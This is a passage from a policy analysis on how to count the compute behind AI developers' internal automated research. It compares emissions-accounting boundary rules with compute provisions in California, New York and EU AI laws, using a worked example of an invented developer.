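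DHL Express Nordic got data from its subcontractors by making reporting on vehicles, distances and fuel efficiency part of their payment scheme. A developer could similarly pay a contractor's final invoice only after the contractor reports its accelerator-hours.

#### A rule about substance

A rule could also require companies to classify a transaction by its substance rather than its legal form. Suppose a developer transfers a research team and its agents to a partner's subsidiary but still sets the team's goals and receives all the results. The rule would still count the hours they use as the developer's direct compute. The 2004 definitions of equity share and financial control already put substance before form.

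But such a rule requires judgment, so two auditors could reach different answers on the same contract. It could also wrongly cover genuine sales. One compromise would be to presume that the hours still belong to the developer for two years after a transfer to an investor, supplier or joint venture partner, if the developer has a right to the results. The developer could overturn the presumption by showing that the recipient now chooses the experiments. While the presumption holds, the recipient would mark the hours as already reported so that they aren't counted twice.

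#### Disclosure of what was left out

The easiest remedy is to make companies list the operations they excluded, with the reason and an estimate of the hours for each. The comparison of financial and operational control in GHG Protocol's draft would produce part of this list. In the July poll's final count, 38 of 47 members supported recommending the comparison.

More disclosure has drawbacks too. At the August meeting, a member was concerned about the number of new disclosure provisions in the draft. A list of excluded clusters could reveal a developer's partners and plans, although a regulator could collect it in confidence.

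A company can list only the omissions it knows about, and it may misjudge their size. When United Technologies, an aerospace and building systems company, began reporting its energy use in 1996, its team at first thought the jet fuel burned in engine tests might be small enough to exclude. The fuel accounted for 9 to 13 percent of the company's annual energy use. A developer could make the same mistake with a research cluster it rents occasionally, so it should have to measure or estimate the hours it uses before deciding to leave them out.

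## How AI laws and compute-accounting proposals already draw the line

California, New York and the European Union already use amounts of compute to decide which developers their AI laws cover, so a regulator designing such a rule could borrow from them. But these laws add up the compute used to develop a particular model, while a report on internal automated research has to cover the compute a particular company used.

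### Model boundary and company boundary

A model boundary includes all the compute that went into one model, whoever supplied it, while a company boundary includes all the compute one company used, for whatever purpose.

Suppose a developer uses 300 million accelerator-hours in a year, all of which count as its direct compute. A data supplier uses another 20 million to generate training data for the developer's new model. In millions of accelerator-hours:

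| Use | Model total | Company total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the new model | 80 | 80 |
| The developer's agents generating data for it | 10 | 10 |
| The supplier generating data for it | 20 | 0 |
| The agents' other research | 0 | 80 |
| Serving customers | 0 | 130 |
| Total | 110 | 300 |

The developer used 90 million hours for automated research, but the model total includes only 10 million of them. The other 80 million might have gone into failed experiments or into tools that will speed up several later models. Adding up the totals for all the developer's models would still omit these hours. If two of the models shared a base model, the sum would also count the base model's training twice.

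Emissions accounting sets boundaries around both companies and products. Operational control, financial control and equity share are three approaches to consolidating a company's emissions. The GHG Protocol published a separate product standard in 2011, which adds up the emissions over a product's life, whichever companies produced them. A boundary around a single AI model resembles this product boundary rather than any of the three consolidation approaches. The compute used for one model therefore doesn't show a developer's total compute, just as the footprint of one car doesn't show a carmaker's total emissions.

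### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

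The definition doesn't mention who owns or runs the chips, so a developer that trains on a rented cluster has to count that compute. The law resembles the workload reading of operational control in this way. But it counts compute separately for each model, so a company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier developer, even if its agents use ten times as much compute on experiments.

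#### Affiliates

The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. This test is closest to financial control, but it also counts parents and sister companies, which the developer's own consolidated accounts leave out. If a company with $10 billion in revenue controls a frontier developer with $20 million, the developer counts as large.

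The law firm Steptoe says in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that affiliates could include major investors. That depends on what counts as control, which the act's definitions don't explain. It would be hard to argue that an investor with 14 percent of the shares and no votes controls a developer.

The law adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose one company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model, and a sister company uses another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so on a strict reading neither company qualifies. A court might reject this reading, since the law also includes the original training run in a modified model's total.

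#### Internal use

Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others, but not when it keeps the model for its own research.

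Neither the summaries nor the transparency report has to contain a compute figure. A developer needs to know whether a model passed 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to tell the state by how much.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. A test based on total research compute would probably be hard for outsiders to verify unless cloud companies also had to report.

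### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and an affiliate almost word for word. Its rules on internal use are also very similar, and, as in California, the risk summaries don't have to include a compute figure.

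New York defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", so the two sister companies above could count as one frontier developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. When partners share control of an operation, the emissions approaches all divide it between them or assign it to one of them, rather than treating the partners as a single company.

#### The cost test that New York dropped

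The original RAISE Act came closer to a company boundary. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. This test added up spending across models but left out compute for research that wasn't part of training a frontier model. The amendment replaced it with California's revenue test, so the current law has no company-wide measure of compute.

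Under an early version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, if a developer sold all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer for legal purposes. This rule works when the boundary is drawn around a model, because the duties stay with the model. It would work badly for automated research, since a buyer of the finished model wouldn't necessarily acquire the agents, the machines or the staff who direct them.

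#### Owners and hosts

The amended act also requires large frontier developers to file an ownership statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50 percent or more. An investor with 27 percent would no longer be listed if the developer went public.

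This is the closest any of these laws comes to equity share, but it doesn't assign compute to the owners. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that runs the program, so the office could arguably ask for accelerator-hours by supplier alongside the owners' names. A developer might object that this power covers only ownership and contact details.

The act mostly doesn't cover cloud companies. A company that only hosts, licenses or uses other developers' models isn't a frontier developer, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York would need a new law to make cloud companies report the compute they supply. The act would also exempt a company that ran a large automated research program entirely with a competitor's model, until it trained a frontier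 model of its own.

### The EU AI Act

The EU gets a compute figure, but only for training. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The company responsible must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

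Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification should give the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explain the method. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

#### Who the provider is

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that places a model on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether it developed the model itself or had someone else develop it. If company A hires company B to develop a model and then markets it, A is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

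This test depends mainly on whose name is on the model, so it doesn't resemble any of the consolidation approaches. A clothing brand that hires a factory normally reports the factory's emissions in scope 3, but under the guidelines a contractor's training compute counts in full toward the model, with no separate category for indirect compute.

Another part of the guidelines resembles operational control. When it isn't clear whether the original provider or another company has modified a model, an important factor may be who controls the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other company generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

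#### Which compute counts

The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. Scope 3 treats purchased goods similarly, by including emissions from waste at earlier stages of production.

But the guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Their examples include exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. AI agents now do a lot of this kind of work, and they, rather than humans, may learn the lessons.

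Suppose training a model takes 8 × 10^24 operations and uses a technique that agents discovered in experiments that took another 4 × 10^24. If people had read the results and changed the training code, the exclusion would cover the experiments and the model would be below the threshold. If the agents read the results and changed the code themselves, the exclusion as literally worded wouldn't apply, and the general rule would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold.

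The Commission probably didn't intend this result, since its examples concern the kind of research rather than who does it. The literal reading also leaves unclear how to allocate the compute. If the technique later helped train five models, the 4 × 10^24 operations could count toward the first model, count toward each of the five, or be divided among them, and the guidelines don't specify which. A company boundary avoids this problem because the developer counts the experiments once, when it runs them.

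#### How precise the figure is

Providers can use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 percent. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 could therefore represent an actual figure anywhere from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. On the chips assumed earlier, 30 percent of the reported figure is nearly 5 million accelerator-hours, enough for a substantial research program. This margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model is near a threshold but too wide for tracking changes in research from one quarter to the next.

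One of the two methods in the guidelines converts accelerator-hours into operations using the earlier formula, so a developer that uses it must already know its accelerator-hours for the training run. The guidelines refer to hardware "used", so rented chips count the same as owned ones. The other method works from the model's design, for example with the approximation based on parameters and training tokens, and needs no record of accelerator-hours.

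#### Internal use

A model can count as placed on the EU market even if nobody outside the company has access to it. The guidelines give the example of a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is "essential for providing a product or service" to others or affects people's rights in the EU.

It isn't clear whether this rule covers automated research. If agents design and train a developer's next commercial model, their work may well be essential to that product. But research contributes only indirectly to providing a service, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Even if the rule applied, the notification would cover the compute used to train the internal model, not the compute the model later used in research.

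The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The threshold of 10^25 operations may change. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, with tens of models expected to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to an update at that point.

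### The Commerce Department's abandoned proposal

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered machines as well as models. US companies and individuals would have had to report every quarter if they were doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and very fast networking.

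At 10^15 operations per second per chip, the second threshold corresponds to 100,000 chips. A cloud company that built such a cluster would have reported the cluster, and a developer that rented it for a large enough training run would have reported the run. The proposal thus required information from both owner and user without deciding whose compute it was. This is closer to the produced and consumed columns adapted from scope 2 than to any single consolidation approach.

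The fit wasn't complete, because the owner would have reported capacity while the user would have reported only very large training runs. If the developer's agents used the rented cluster for thousands of small experiments, the cloud company would have reported the cluster, but the developer wouldn't have had to report the experiments. It was also unclear whether a developer with a long exclusive lease had "come into possession" of a cluster. If it had, both companies might have reported the same machines.

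The proposal was based on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

### Published accounting principles

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is the most detailed independent proposal. Its seven principles are meant for laws that apply above a certain level of compute or cost. The main one is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including failed branches and work that didn't feed directly into the final model.

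Casper and colleagues also treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that companies can't stay below a threshold by splitting a project. Under this rule, an investor that ran experiments for a developer under a joint development contract would be part of the same developer, and all the investor's hours on the project would count. The emissions approaches have no equivalent, because they start from separate companies and allocate operations among them. New York's phrase "acting in concert" is similar but could also cover companies without a formal agreement.

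A company report is harder to prepare for a combined developer, because the partners would have to agree on who files it and each would still have its own research outside the partnership. If a cloud company had formal partnerships with two competing developers, a regulator would need to treat the two projects separately.

The principles and the EU guidelines give different answers for several kinds of compute:

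| Compute used for | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discarded training branches | Leave out if only people learned from them | Count |
| Training a larger model to teach the final one | Leave out | Count |
| Training an open model that the developer builds on | Count | Leave out, unless the developer released it recently |
| Evaluating the model's capabilities | Leave out | Count |
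| Testing only for dangers to society | Leave out | Leave out |

The second row can matter a great deal. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to improve V3.

#### The narrower method

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published a narrower method in May 2024. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the method would count only end-to-end training, leaving out discarded branches and recomputation (repeating calculations during training to save memory). Developers could adapt the calculation to the context. Both proposals allow reasonable approximations.

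The argument for the broader method is that exempting some activities gives developers a reason to move work into them. A developer could train ten versions of a model, keep the best and report a tenth of the compute. It could also use most of its compute on a teacher model that doesn't count.

The narrower method has advantages for predicting what one model can do. Operations in a discarded branch don't change the final model's weights, so counting them could give two identical models very different totals just because one team made more mistakes. End-to-end training is also easier to define and check. The broader method requires assigning shared research to particular models, and Casper and colleagues accept that basic research will remain a gray area.

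The broader method is better for a report on automated research. Agents may run thousands of experiments and discard nearly all of them, and the narrower method would leave out most of that compute. The objection about shared research mostly doesn't apply, because a company total doesn't need to assign each experiment to a model.

#### Itemized reports and exemptions

Casper and colleagues would require an itemized report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. A developer that doesn't know how much compute its calls to another company's model used could estimate it from the market price of compute. These ideas apply easily to a company boundary and are similar to the GHG Protocol's draft rules on showing data quality and justifying exclusions.

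Cost could also be a useful check on reported compute. Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because bills for outside services are easy to audit even when the compute behind them isn't. If a developer's spending on outside models tripled while its reported indirect compute stayed flat, an auditor would have reason to ask why.

The exemption for work that only reduces societal risks suits compute reporting less well. It makes sense for a threshold that triggers legal duties, because developers shouldn't face more regulation for testing their models more thoroughly. But agents that use 20 million accelerator-hours on safety experiments are doing automated research, and some of what they learn may make models more capable. A reporting rule should count those hours but let the developer list them separately.

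## One developer's compute counted under each rule, and the choice between rules

A regulator that wants a company total instead of a model total could use or adapt one of the emissions approaches, but the choice can change the answer by a factor of four. Take an invented developer whose automated research relies on 84 million accelerator-hours in one quarter:

| Source of compute | Million accelerator-hours |
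| --- | --- |
| Its own data center | 10 |
| A cluster rented for its sole use from a cloud company | 40 |
| On-demand instances from the same cloud company | 5 |
| Machines of a wholly owned subsidiary | 5 |
| Calls to another firm's model | 4 |
| A joint venture | 20 |
| Total | 84 |

The developer's staff run its data center and the subsidiary's machines. The cloud company owns 25 percent of the developer. The developer owns 40 percent of the joint venture and shares financial control of it, but the partner runs the venture's machines and chooses the experiments. The developer can use everything the venture learns, so its research relies on all 20 million of the venture's compute hours.

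### The direct figures

The results below extrapolate GHG Protocol's rules to compute and are in millions of accelerator-hours.

| Rule | Calculation | Direct | Indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational control, facility reading | 10 + 5 | 15 | 69 |
| Operational control, workload reading | 10 + 40 + 5 + 5 | 60 | 24 |
| Financial control or equity share, 2004 rules, operating lease | 10 + 5 + 8 | 23 | 61 |
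| Financial control or equity share, 2004 rules, finance lease | 10 + 40 + 5 + 8 | 63 | 21 |
| Financial control, 2025 draft, cluster off the balance sheet | 10 + 5 | 15 | 69 |
| Financial control, 2025 draft, cluster on the balance sheet, option A | 10 + 40 + 5 | 55 | 29 |

Under the facility reading, the developer counts only the machines that it and its subsidiary run. The cluster, the on-demand instances, the model calls and the venture are all indirect. The workload reading adds the cluster and the on-demand instances, because the developer chooses the jobs they run. It leaves out the model calls, because the developer supplies only the input to another firm's program, and the venture, because the partner chooses the experiments.

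Under the 2004 rules, financial control and equity share both include 40 percent of the venture, or 8 million hours. They give the same total here partly because the developer owns all of its subsidiary. If it owned 80 percent, the operating-lease total would fall to 22 million hours under equity share but stay at 23 million under financial control. Under both rules, the on-demand hours, the model calls and the partner's 12 million hours are indirect, and so is the cluster if it is on an operating lease.

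The 2025 draft moves the venture out of the direct figure because neither partner consolidates it. The direct figure is then 15 million hours, the same as under the facility reading but for a different reason. With the cluster on the balance sheet, only the on-demand hours, the model calls and the venture are indirect.

The accounting treatment of one rental contract therefore changes the reported figure by 40 million hours, nearly half the total. It could affect the first row too. Appendix F presumes that a lessee operates what it leases, so under the facility reading the developer would report 55 million, or 15 million if it rebutted that presumption. Option B would also give 55 million under the draft, even for a 12-month lease that the developer kept off its balance sheet.

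The indirect column includes all of the venture's hours that aren't direct. A rule copied strictly from scope 3 would cover only the developer's 40 percent share, so the developer's report would omit 12 million hours in every row.

### What the cloud company would report

The cloud company supplied 45 million of the 84 million hours. Its direct figure in this case depends on the rule as much as the developer's does.

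| Rule | Cloud company | Both companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational control, facility reading | 45 | 60 |
| Operational control, workload reading | 0 | 60 |
| Financial control, 2004 rules, operating lease | 45 | 68 |
| Financial control, 2004 rules, finance lease | 5 | 68 |
| Equity share, 2004 rules, operating lease | 50.75 | 73.75 |
| Equity share, 2004 rules, finance lease | 20.75 | 83.75 |
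| Financial control, 2025 draft, cluster off the developer's balance sheet | 45 | 60 |
| Financial control, 2025 draft, cluster on the developer's balance sheet, option A | 45 or 5 | 100 or 60 |

The equity share figures include a quarter of the developer's own direct compute. With an operating lease, that is 5.75 million of 23 million hours, on top of the 45 million hours on the cloud company's machines.

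In the last row, the cloud company counts 45 million if the cluster is also on its balance sheet. Together, the two companies would then report 100 million direct hours, although the research used only 84 million. Option B would avoid this because only the developer has the right to use the cluster.

Under the draft, the cloud company would also report its stake in the developer as an investment. Ignoring debt, it would report a quarter of the developer's 84 million hours, or 21 million. But 11.25 million of those ran on the cloud company's own machines, so it could report them twice, once as direct compute and once as indirect. A compute rule would need to require investors to subtract any hours they had supplied themselves.

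### The layered method

Under GHG Protocol's draft, a company reports emissions from what it controls financially. It should separately report emissions from what it controls only operationally if the first report gives an incomplete picture.

Suppose the developer rents the cluster on a 12-month lease, keeps the lease off its balance sheet and reports under option A. Its base figure is 15 million hours. The second layer is 45 million hours on the workload reading, which counts the cluster and the on-demand instances. It is zero on the facility reading, because the developer runs only the machines already in the base. The layered method would therefore add no hours to this developer's base figure unless the compute rule also adopted the workload reading.

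With that reading, the method makes the dispute over leases less important, because the two layers add up to 60 million whether or not the cluster is on the balance sheet. If it were, the base would be 55 million and the second layer 5 million.

The working group also considered dual reporting, according to GHG Protocol's December update. This would mean that a company publishes a full total under each approach, here 15 million and 60 million. Dual reporting is slightly more informative than reporting the two layers. For example, if an outside company ran the subsidiary's research, the developer's operational control total would fall to 55 million, but its two layers would still be 15 million and 45 million.

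Members disagreed about whether the second layer should count toward the inventory total. In a poll of the boundaries subgroup, 13 of 19 respondents wanted it kept separate, according to GHG Protocol's April minutes. The other six wanted one total, broken down into emissions under financial control only, under operational control only, and under both. At an earlier meeting of the full group, 23 of 45 members opposed separate reporting and 17 supported it. GHG Protocol's staff favored separate reporting, partly because an inventory based on a single approach is easier to use with other disclosure programs. In GHG Protocol's final count of the July poll, 38 of 49 members supported wording that keeps the second layer separate, nine of them with minor edits.

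Compute has few existing disclosure programs to fit in with, so that reason is weaker here. Keeping the layers apart would also give the developer a headline figure of 15 million hours for a quarter in which it directed 60 million.

#### The screening comparison

To decide whether it needs the second layer, a company would list its entities, operations and assets and check each against both kinds of control. Most of the working group supports recommending this comparison. Using the draft definition of financial control and the workload reading, the developer's comparison would look like this:

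| Source of compute | Hours (millions) | Financial control | Operational control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own data center | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidiary's machines | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Rented cluster | 40 | No | Yes |
| On-demand instances | 5 | No | Yes |
| Calls to another firm's model | 4 | No | No |
| Joint venture | 20 | No | No |

The comparison would show readers that 45 million hours are missing from the base. It would not help with the last two rows, because neither kind of control covers them. If the developer moved 30 million hours of work from the cluster to the venture and let the partner direct it, the gap between the approaches would shrink from 45 million to 15 million hours. The developer would then look more transparent, even though it directed less of the research it relied on.

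Under the draft, a developer could also avoid publishing the comparison, which is meant for companies that depart from the recommended approach. The draft recommends the second layer only if it "enables" a fair representation, so a developer could decide that it didn't, publish 15 million hours and say it had followed the recommendation. However, GHG Protocol plans to define fair representation as following its accounting principles, which include completeness, and it would be hard to call this developer's base figure complete.

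A compute rule could avoid the argument by requiring every developer to make the comparison and setting a numerical trigger for the second layer, such as 5 percent of the base. In this example the second layer is three times the base, well above that trigger.

The order of the steps also matters. According to GHG Protocol's minutes of the July meeting, one member warned that companies might find a loophole if the text didn't make clear whether to draw the boundary or apply the exclusion limits first. Another suggested a decision tree. Staff answered that the boundary comes first.

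The developer's model calls, which total 4 million hours, show why. If the developer could apply a 5 percent limit to all 84 million hours before drawing a boundary, it could omit 4.2 million hours, enough to leave out the calls entirely. If it draws the boundary first, the limit applies only to its indirect compute, so it could omit 3.45 million hours under the draft's financial control approach or 1.2 million under the workload reading. Neither amount is enough to leave out all the calls.

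### The statement the developer would publish

Under the layered method, with the off-balance-sheet lease, the developer might publish the following statement:

> This statement covers the Company and its wholly owned subsidiary for the second quarter. It gives the compute behind the Company's internal automated research in accelerator-hours, converted to a common chip type. The Company used 15 million hours on operations under its financial control: 10 million in its own data center and 5 million on its subsidiary's machines. The Company and its subsidiary run these machines. The Company had operational but not financial control of a further 45 million hours: 40 million on a cluster rented for its sole use under a 12-month lease, and 5 million rented on demand. The Company has operational control of a job if its staff or agents choose the program and can stop it. The research also relied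 on 24 million hours that the Company did not control. It estimates that calls to another firm's model took 4 million of these, based on the number of tokens. A joint venture used the other 20 million, according to the partner that runs it. The Company owns 40 percent of the venture, shares financial control of it and may use all of its results. The partner chooses the experiments. One cloud company, which owns 25 percent of the Company, supplied 45 million of the hours in this statement. The Company has not knowingly left out any compute used for this research. Its boundary has not changed since the first quarter.

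The statement is longer than a single number, but a reader can use it to calculate most of the other totals. Adding the first two amounts gives the total of 60 million under the workload reading, and adding 40 percent of the venture's compute to the first amount gives the total of 23 million under the 2004 rules. The sentence about who chooses the program matters most, because without it a reader couldn't tell which reading of operational control the developer had used.

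### What a compute figure is for

Emissions rules assign responsibility for a harm that adds up across companies. Ten companies that each emit 8.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide do as much damage as one that emits 84 million. Under GHG Protocol's draft objectives, which fit this purpose, an inventory should help a company manage and reduce its emissions and track its progress, and should make reports easier to compare.

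Research doesn't add up in the same way. Ten rival developers with 8.4 million accelerator-hours each would probably repeat many of each other's experiments, and none could run an experiment that needed 20 million. A single developer with 84 million could run it and use the result to design the next one.

This could matter because, according to Chan and colleagues, many copies of an AI researcher could work in parallel for as long as there was compute to run them, and their improvements could lead to more capable AI that found further improvements. They add that shortages of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow this cycle. Delaney and colleagues want detailed reporting on automated research because the reports could give governments and the public early warning that AI capabilities are accelerating.

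For that purpose, the figure should show how much research one developer can automate. Dividing the hours fairly among owners, suppliers and customers matters less. It also matters less if two companies list the same hours, as both partners in the joint venture could, provided a regulator removes the overlap when it adds up developers' totals.

### Which rule fits

One way to compare the rules is to vary the developer's contracts and see which figures change. Under a good rule, the figure should change when someone else starts directing the research, but not when only the paperwork changes. The table starts from the off-balance-sheet lease under option A and makes one change at a time.

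| Change | Facility reading | Workload reading | Draft financial control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| The developer buys the cluster, but the cloud company still runs it | 15 | 60 | 55 |
| The developer sells its data center to a company that runs it, and rents it back for 12 months | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| The developer buys enough of the venture to consolidate it, but the partner still directs the research | 15 | 60 | 35 |
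| The developer takes over choosing the venture's experiments, with no change in the accounts | 15 | 80 | 15 |

Under the first three changes, the same people and agents still choose the same experiments, but the total under draft financial control ranges from 5 million to 55 million hours. Under the last change, the developer directs another 20 million hours of research, and only the total under the workload reading reflects this.

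The workload reading therefore seems the best basis for the main figure. A compute rule could keep the GHG Protocol's two layers in reverse order. The developer would report 60 million hours first, note that 15 million of them were under its financial control, and list separately any hours it controlled only financially. It would then report the 24 million indirect hours. Cloud companies would report the hours on the machines they run, because a regulator that wanted to inspect or stop the research would need to know where it was happening.

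The best argument for financial control is that it reveals more about what a developer could do next. Suppose the developer's own data center also spends 100 million hours a quarter serving customers. The developer could switch some of those chips to research within days, but a report on automated research would show none of them until it did. Financial control doesn't fully capture what a developer could do, because a developer can also redirect chips it rents. A better report would give the total hours the developer controls for all purposes next to the hours it spends on automated research.

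Under the workload reading, a developer that pays others to do its research also gets a low figure. If it moved everything to partners that chose the experiments, its direct compute would be zero. That may be accurate, since the developer would have given up a good deal of control. But it would still receive the results, so the indirect figure has to be compulsory.

### Objections

#### Confidentiality

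Developers have good reasons to keep some of these numbers private. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of compute allocation could reveal a developer's research strategy, and that competitors could learn about a new training run well before release from disclosures about internal models. They suggest normalized or high-level summaries for public reports.

The developer could publish an index instead of the number of hours. If it directed 48 million hours in the first quarter and 60 million in the second, it would report 100 and then 125. It could also publish that it directed 71 percent of the hours its research relied on.

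The developer would have to be careful about reporting further percentages. Suppose it also reported that the rented cluster supplied 48 percent of the hours. A competitor that knew the cluster had about 18,300 chips could calculate that the cluster provided roughly 40 million hours a quarter, and that the developer's total was therefore around 84 million. The full boundary statement, with its breakdown by supplier, probably belongs in a confidential filing.

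An index also wouldn't address the worry that a visible shift toward internal research could speed up a race, because it would show that shift. Publishing it two or three quarters late would help a little. The industry-wide totals that Chan and colleagues suggest would hide the shift better, but only if they cover enough companies. If a total covers only two developers, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's.

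#### Suppliers' data

A member told the July meeting that lessees often struggle to get physical data from lessors and instead estimate from what they spent. Another replied that the lease could require the lessor to share the data. In April, a member said that tenants can control an activity even if they lack access to its data.

This is less of a problem for the workload figure than it might seem, because the developer should have its own logs for most of the 60 million hours and has bills for the 45 million it rented. It depends on other companies mainly for the 24 million indirect hours. The estimate of 4 million hours for model calls is the least certain part, but if it were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total would still be between 82 million and 88 million.

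The venture is a bigger risk because the figure for its 20 million hours comes from a partner that may not want to share it. The developer could make quarterly figures a condition of its next investment. Without that leverage, it should state that it doesn't have the figure.

#### Cost

Reporting on two bases takes more work than reporting on one. At the July meeting, a member with experience of several reporting regimes said that companies also have to monitor changes in accounting standards. Those changes would affect the comparison with financial control, but not the workload figure.

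For a large developer, reporting probably costs little compared with the research itself. At $3 an hour, 84 million hours of compute cost about $250 million a quarter, so a reporting team that cost $1 million a quarter would add 0.4 percent. Chan and colleagues think companies can track the distribution of compute relatively easily.

The same team would be a heavy burden for a startup that used 100,000 hours, about $300,000 worth. A rule could exempt developers below a certain number of hours. It should count indirect hours toward that threshold, or a developer could qualify for the exemption by giving its research to partners.

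#### Judgment that an assurer can check

The most serious objection to the workload reading is that it depends on judgment. Whether the developer or its partner directs the venture's research is partly a matter of opinion, and the direct figure is either 60 million or 80 million depending on the answer. Financial control also requires judgment, but an auditor has often already reviewed that judgment.

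The GHG Protocol may not offer much guidance on checking what developers report. In June, its working group split almost evenly on whether to leave outside assurance out of the new standard, with 47 percent in favor and 45 percent against. In July, 15 of 48 members wanted to require companies to disclose whether they had obtained assurance, 15 wanted to recommend disclosure, three wanted to make it optional and 15 wanted to leave it out. One argument for leaving it out, that assurance is a matter for regulators, doesn't apply to a compute rule that a regulator writes.

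Such a rule should require assurance and make the developer submit even an unfavorable result. When a member asked in July whether a company could withhold a negative opinion, GHG Protocol's staff acknowledged that it might be able to in voluntary reporting.

The rule could also limit how much depends on the assurer's opinion. For the cluster, the assurer could rely on the scheduler's records and the cloud company's bill. For the venture, it could read the research agreement and the minutes of the meetings where the experiments were chosen.

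If the evidence is mixed, the developer should publish both totals: 60 million hours if the partner directs the venture and 80 million if the developer does. Two assurers might disagree about which total is right, but both could confirm the venture's 20 million hours and who attended the meetings.
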